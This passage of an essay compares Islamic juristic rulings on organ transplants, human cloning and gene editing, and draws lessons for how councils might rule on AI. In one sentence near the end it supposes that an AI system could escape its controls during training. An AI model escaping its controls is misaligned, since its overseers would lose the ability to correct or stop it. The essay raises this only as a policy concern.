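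Supporters of donation agree that the body has dignity. Darul Ifta Birmingham, a British fatwa office, reports two of their arguments, that a respectful operation is not mutilation and that necessity can override the body's dignity. A jurist who accepts only the second argument, and thinks donation is wrong except in dire necessity, could allow a liver transplant that saves a life but refuse a cornea transplant that only improves someone's sight, while a jurist who accepts the first could allow both.

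The maxim about similar injuries can also support either side. Opponents cite a hadith against breaking the bones of the dead, usually worded as likening this to breaking the bones of the living. If injuring a corpse is as bad as injuring a living person, taking a dead person's kidney removes one harm by committing a similar one. But *Islamic descriptions of the human bodily dignity in the dead* records that the Hanbali jurist Abu al-Khattab applied the hadith to bones but not flesh, and thought it showed that both acts are forbidden, not that they are equally grave. On that reading, a surgeon does a smaller injury to the dead to prevent a greater one to the living, which article 27 allows.

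In *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*, Butt (2022), a British mufti with Deobandi training, accepts transplants if there is medical necessity, willing consent, respect for the body, no more than minor harm to a living donor, and a reasonable chance of success. He shows that the problem is older than modern surgery. Abu Yusuf, Abu Hanifa's pupil, allowed a man to put back his own fallen tooth but not to replace it with a dead man's.

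The condition about success helps to explain Shafi's ruling. Surgeons performed the first human heart transplant only in December 1967, and patients' bodies often rejected transplanted organs in those years. Necessity is a weak justification for an operation that will probably fail, so the prohibition was easier to defend when Shafi wrote it than it is now.

Many of Shafi's followers still keep to his fatwa. Maravia interviewed 30 people in Britain, mostly religious scholars and health workers. The interviewees did not criticise Shafi himself, but they complained that people who apply his fatwa to today's hospitals are "stuck at the haram" (the forbidden), and that he shows no sign of having consulted doctors. Permissive fatwas from other bodies have had little effect on British South Asian Muslims. One British mufti told an earlier researcher that the international academy could say whatever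 it wanted, but people from the subcontinent would follow Taqi Usmani, Shafi's son.

### The North American ruling

The Fiqh Council of North America, a body of jurists from the United States and Canada, unanimously approved its own fatwa in December 2018. Some members had spent more than two years meeting surgeons, donors' families and ethicists, and had held a mock debate. Padela and Auda, who both took part, reproduce the fatwa's text.

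The council permits donation in principle and uses the harm rules to set limits:

- **Blocking the means** is one of its grounds for forbidding the sale of organs, since traffickers prey on refugees and migrant workers.
- **The no-harm principle** rules out taking a vital organ from a living donor or doing a donor considerable harm. Doctors, patients and families assess smaller risks case by case.
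- **Caution** leads it to exclude brain-dead donors, because both doctors and jurists dispute whether they are dead.

Shafi and the North American council both feared a trade in bodies, but he forbade donation, while the council forbade only payment. The council's rule is better where the authorities can enforce it, because it stops traffickers but still lets a woman give her brother a kidney. Where they can't enforce it, a trafficker can call a sale a gift, so the case for Shafi's rule is stronger.

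The organisations that collect organs had asked the council for help, and one of them commented on what the fatwa should contain. They knew the procedures well but also wanted more donors. They evidently did not get everything they might have wanted, since the council still excluded brain-dead donors. Jurists who rule on frontier AI will face the same difficulty, because the people who know most about the systems usually work for companies that want permission to build them.

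### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. By early July the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy had published *Human Cloning* (1997), which forbade cloning human beings by any method but allowed cloning in microbes, plants and animals where it serves the general interest and prevents harm.

As far as the council knew, nobody had yet cloned an adult human. The ruling is therefore a precedent for forbidding a technology before it has hurt anyone, which is what critics of superintelligence want. The council also rejected the idea that people may apply a discovery "just because such an application is technically possible", an objection that someone could also raise against an AI laboratory.

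The council appealed to human dignity, the nature God gave people, and parenthood and marriage, rather than to the likelihood of an accident. Islamic Law Blog's *Does Islamic Law Support Human Cloning?* (2019) notes that the council relied mainly on the Quran and cited a single hadith. The council could have made a good argument from harm, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and similar odds in humans would have meant many miscarriages and perhaps sick children. Unlike the argument from dignity, that argument would lose its force if cloning became safe. A jurist who wanted to forbid an AI system only because it was dangerous would be arguing from harm, as the council did not.

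Blocking the means had only a secondary role. The council condemned human cloning itself, so it did not need the doctrine to forbid the practice. But it also called on Muslim countries to "close all direct and indirect channels" to institutions and foreign experts who might use those countries as a testing ground. This is blocking the means in substance, though the resolution does not name the doctrine.

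The council applied this reasoning narrowly. It urged Muslim countries to strengthen their own genetic research so that they would not have to depend on others. A stricter jurist might have forbidden cloning sheep as well as people, because scientists who learn to clone sheep learn much of what they would need to clone people.

Some Shi'i jurists were more permissive. Muhammad Sa'id al-Hakim (also spelled al-Hakeem), a senior jurist in Najaf, Iraq, answered questions about cloning from Muslims in Britain, published in English as *Jurisprudence of Human Cloning*. He holds that the scientific process is permissible unless it involves something unlawful, such as looking at or touching another person's private parts. He answers the objection that cloning produces a child outside the family by saying that Islamic law nowhere obliges people always to follow the usual natural ways.

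Al-Hakim in effect applied the presumption of permissibility and asked for a text that forbids cloning. The verses on human dignity that the council cited would not satisfy him, because they do not mention how a child must be conceived. Other Shi'i jurists took a middle position, allowing cloning in principle but forbidding it if it would cause social harm, such as confusion about people's identities. Their ruling depends on a prediction of harm, so new evidence could change it.

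### Treatment, enhancement and heredity

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's council took much longer over genetic engineering. It postponed a decision in *Heredity, Genetic Engineering, and the Human Genome* (1998) and again in *Genetic Engineering and the Human Genome from an Islamic Perspective* (2012), this time ordering a specialist seminar. It ruled a year later, in *Heredity, Genetic Engineering and Human Genome* (2013).

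Nobody may carry out research or treatment on a person's genome, the full set of their genes, without first assessing the risks and benefits. Doctors may treat a patient's body cells if the treatment does no more harm than the disease, will most likely heal the patient or relieve pain, and has no available alternative. "Most likely" is the standard of preponderant belief. In blocking the means, the person who wants to ban an act must usually meet this standard, but here the doctor must meet it before acting.

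The council forbade enhancement, such as changing someone's genes to alter their appearance, calling it a needless change to God's creation and an abuse of human dignity. According to Islamweb, the Muslim World League's academy similarly forbade attempts to improve the human race but permitted genetic engineering against disease if it causes no greater harm.

The other line concerns heredity. A change to a patient's lung cells affects only the patient, but a change to sperm or eggs can pass to children and grandchildren, who never agreed to it. The council forbade treating reproductive cells "in their present form", because of the danger and especially because a third person's cells might confuse a child's lineage. The wording leaves room for a different ruling on a different technique. If doctors edited an embryo from a married couple's own egg and sperm, for instance, the danger would be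 the only remaining objection, since the child's lineage would be clear.

The council returned to the subject in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Human Genome and Future Bioengineering* (2019). By then scientists had CRISPR, a tool for rewriting DNA. The council allowed genome editing for medical purposes, under strict regulation, once medical authorities have confirmed that it is safe and effective, and forbade cosmetic uses. In *Ethical Considerations in Human Genome Editing*, Muhsin, Awang and Heng assess CRISPR by the legal maxims and call it one of the most promising tools in the field.

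A year earlier the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. The edits violated both of the council's restrictions, since the embryos had no genetic disease to cure and the changes could pass to their descendants. The 2019 resolution does not mention heritable editing, but it confirms the earlier resolution, so the ban on treating reproductive cells presumably still stands.

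The council did forbid one technique that affects heredity, the replacement of a woman's faulty mitochondria with those from another woman's egg. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and contain a little DNA of their own. The council objected that the technique confuses kinship and might cause an incurable disease. Good results in other countries could reduce the fear of disease, but they would not resolve the objection about kinship.

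### What the rulings have in common

The council followed much the same method each time. It considered each use of the technology separately, attached conditions, listened to experts and later returned to some of the questions it had left open. Its resolution on AI seems sparse by comparison.

| Subject | Permitted on conditions | Forbidden | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | Blood, skin, organs from the dead | A living person's heart; selling organs | Fetal and genital transplants, 1990 |
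| Cloning | Microbes, plants and animals | Human beings | A promise to monitor discoveries |
| Genetic engineering | Treating body cells | Enhancement; current treatment of reproductive cells | Genome editing, 2019 |
| AI (Resolution 258) | Developing and using AI | No named use | Symposia recommended |

### One model with many uses

Permitting some uses of a technology and forbidding others is easy when each use is a separate event. A hospital can permit kidney transplants and refuse to buy organs, and its staff will know which they are doing. This is harder with a general-purpose AI model, which may help a student with an essay and a forger with a fake passport in the same minute.

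Cloning is a closer comparison, because the same technique works for sheep and for people. The council still distinguished between its uses, and inspectors have a fair chance of enforcing that distinction because cloning a human being requires a laboratory, a woman to carry the child and nine months. A similar rule for AI models would be harder to enforce, since a person can make a forbidden request in private in a few seconds.

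Allowing some uses of a model and forbidding others would therefore work best where an institution, such as a court or a hospital, can see what people do with the model. It would not help with a danger that arises before anyone uses the model, such as a system escaping its controls during training.

Jurists could instead rule on AI by stage. The 2013 resolution has separate rules for genetic tests before marriage, before implantation, during pregnancy and after birth. A council could similarly rule separately on training a model, using it inside the company, selling access to it and publishing its weights. No council is known to have done this.

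The distinction between body cells and reproductive cells also suggests which AI systems need the most care. A fault in a model that a hospital uses to read scans may harm that hospital's patients, but it won't affect any more of them once the hospital stops using the model. If a company uses a faulty model to help train the next one, the fault might pass to its successors, and engineers might not notice it until several generations later. The comparison is loose, since engineers can retrain a model, which isn't possible with a person who inherits an altered gene, but it is a reason to require stronger evidence before letting AI systems build other AI systems.

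The medical conditions are harder to apply to AI. Doctors must justify intervening in the human body because it is protected by default, whereas Resolution 258 presumes that AI is permissible. A jurist who wanted developers to show that a model was "most likely" beneficial would first have to argue that exposing the public to a serious danger is more like surgery than like ordinary trade. Consent is another obstacle, because people cannot opt out of a catastrophe caused by somebody else's model the way a kidney donor can weigh the risk and refuse.

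### When the technology changes faster than the rulings

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2024) collected the resolutions of its 2nd to 25th sessions, held between 1985 and 2023, or about one every 20 months. At the session that ruled on AI, in May 2025, the council had five days for twelve subjects, including child welfare and digital games.

Ahmad (2026), in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, argues that jurists deliberate for months or years while AI's medical abilities advance in weeks or months. He contrasts the North American council's two years of deliberation with two advances in detecting hidden consciousness that researchers published in October and November 2024. He finds no Islamic body with a standing arrangement for keeping up with these advances. He also writes, incorrectly, that the North American council accepted brain death.

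In Ahmad's main example, an AI system reports an 87% chance that a patient has irreversibly lost brain function and a 13% chance that some activity remains. Some modern writers attach percentages to the grades of belief, and on their scale 13% is a mere fancy. But Ahmad argues that where a life is in doubt, caution requires doctors to rule out the possibility that the patient is alive. A doctor might once have dismissed a vague doubt, but would have to address a recorded figure of 13%. More precise information could therefore make it harder to permit the same operation, which jurists who accepted brain death as death in the 1980s could not have considered.

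The cloning resolution shows that a council can act within five months. But the question was fairly simple, and the answer did not depend on how well cloning worked. A ruling on whether a particular AI system is safe enough would depend on how well that system worked, and would need revising whenever the system changed.

Ahmad proposes standing technical committees with regular access to AI researchers and neurologists. Medicine already has something similar in the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, which helped prepare the Academy's work on cloning and the genome. Ghaly (2019), in *Islamic Ethical Perspectives*, describes it as the most active of the three bodies that deal with bioethics. The National's *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) calls for an "AI Fatwa Council" of scholars, engineers and ethicists, and cites organ transplants as a precedent. However,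 the council's stated aim would be to accelerate innovation responsibly, which might make it reluctant to tell a developer to stop.

A committee would be more useful if it could apply the jurists' ruling without consulting them again. Under the 2019 resolution on genome editing, for example, doctors may use a technique once medical authorities accredit it. A council could likewise forbid a class of AI models until a named body confirmed that they met a stated safety standard. It would have to choose that body carefully, because engineers have not agreed on such a standard, and the choice of body might determine the outcome of more cases than the ruling itself.

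Jurists also need a rule for the time before they decide. When the Academy postponed its ruling on genetic engineering in 1998, it set no interim limits, and it did not rule on the substance until 2013. The North American council excluded brain-dead donors while asking for more research. For a dangerous AI system, setting limits during the research is safer, provided the jurists also set a date to reconsider. Otherwise a temporary prohibition may last as long as Shafi's, which many British Muslims still follow almost sixty years later.
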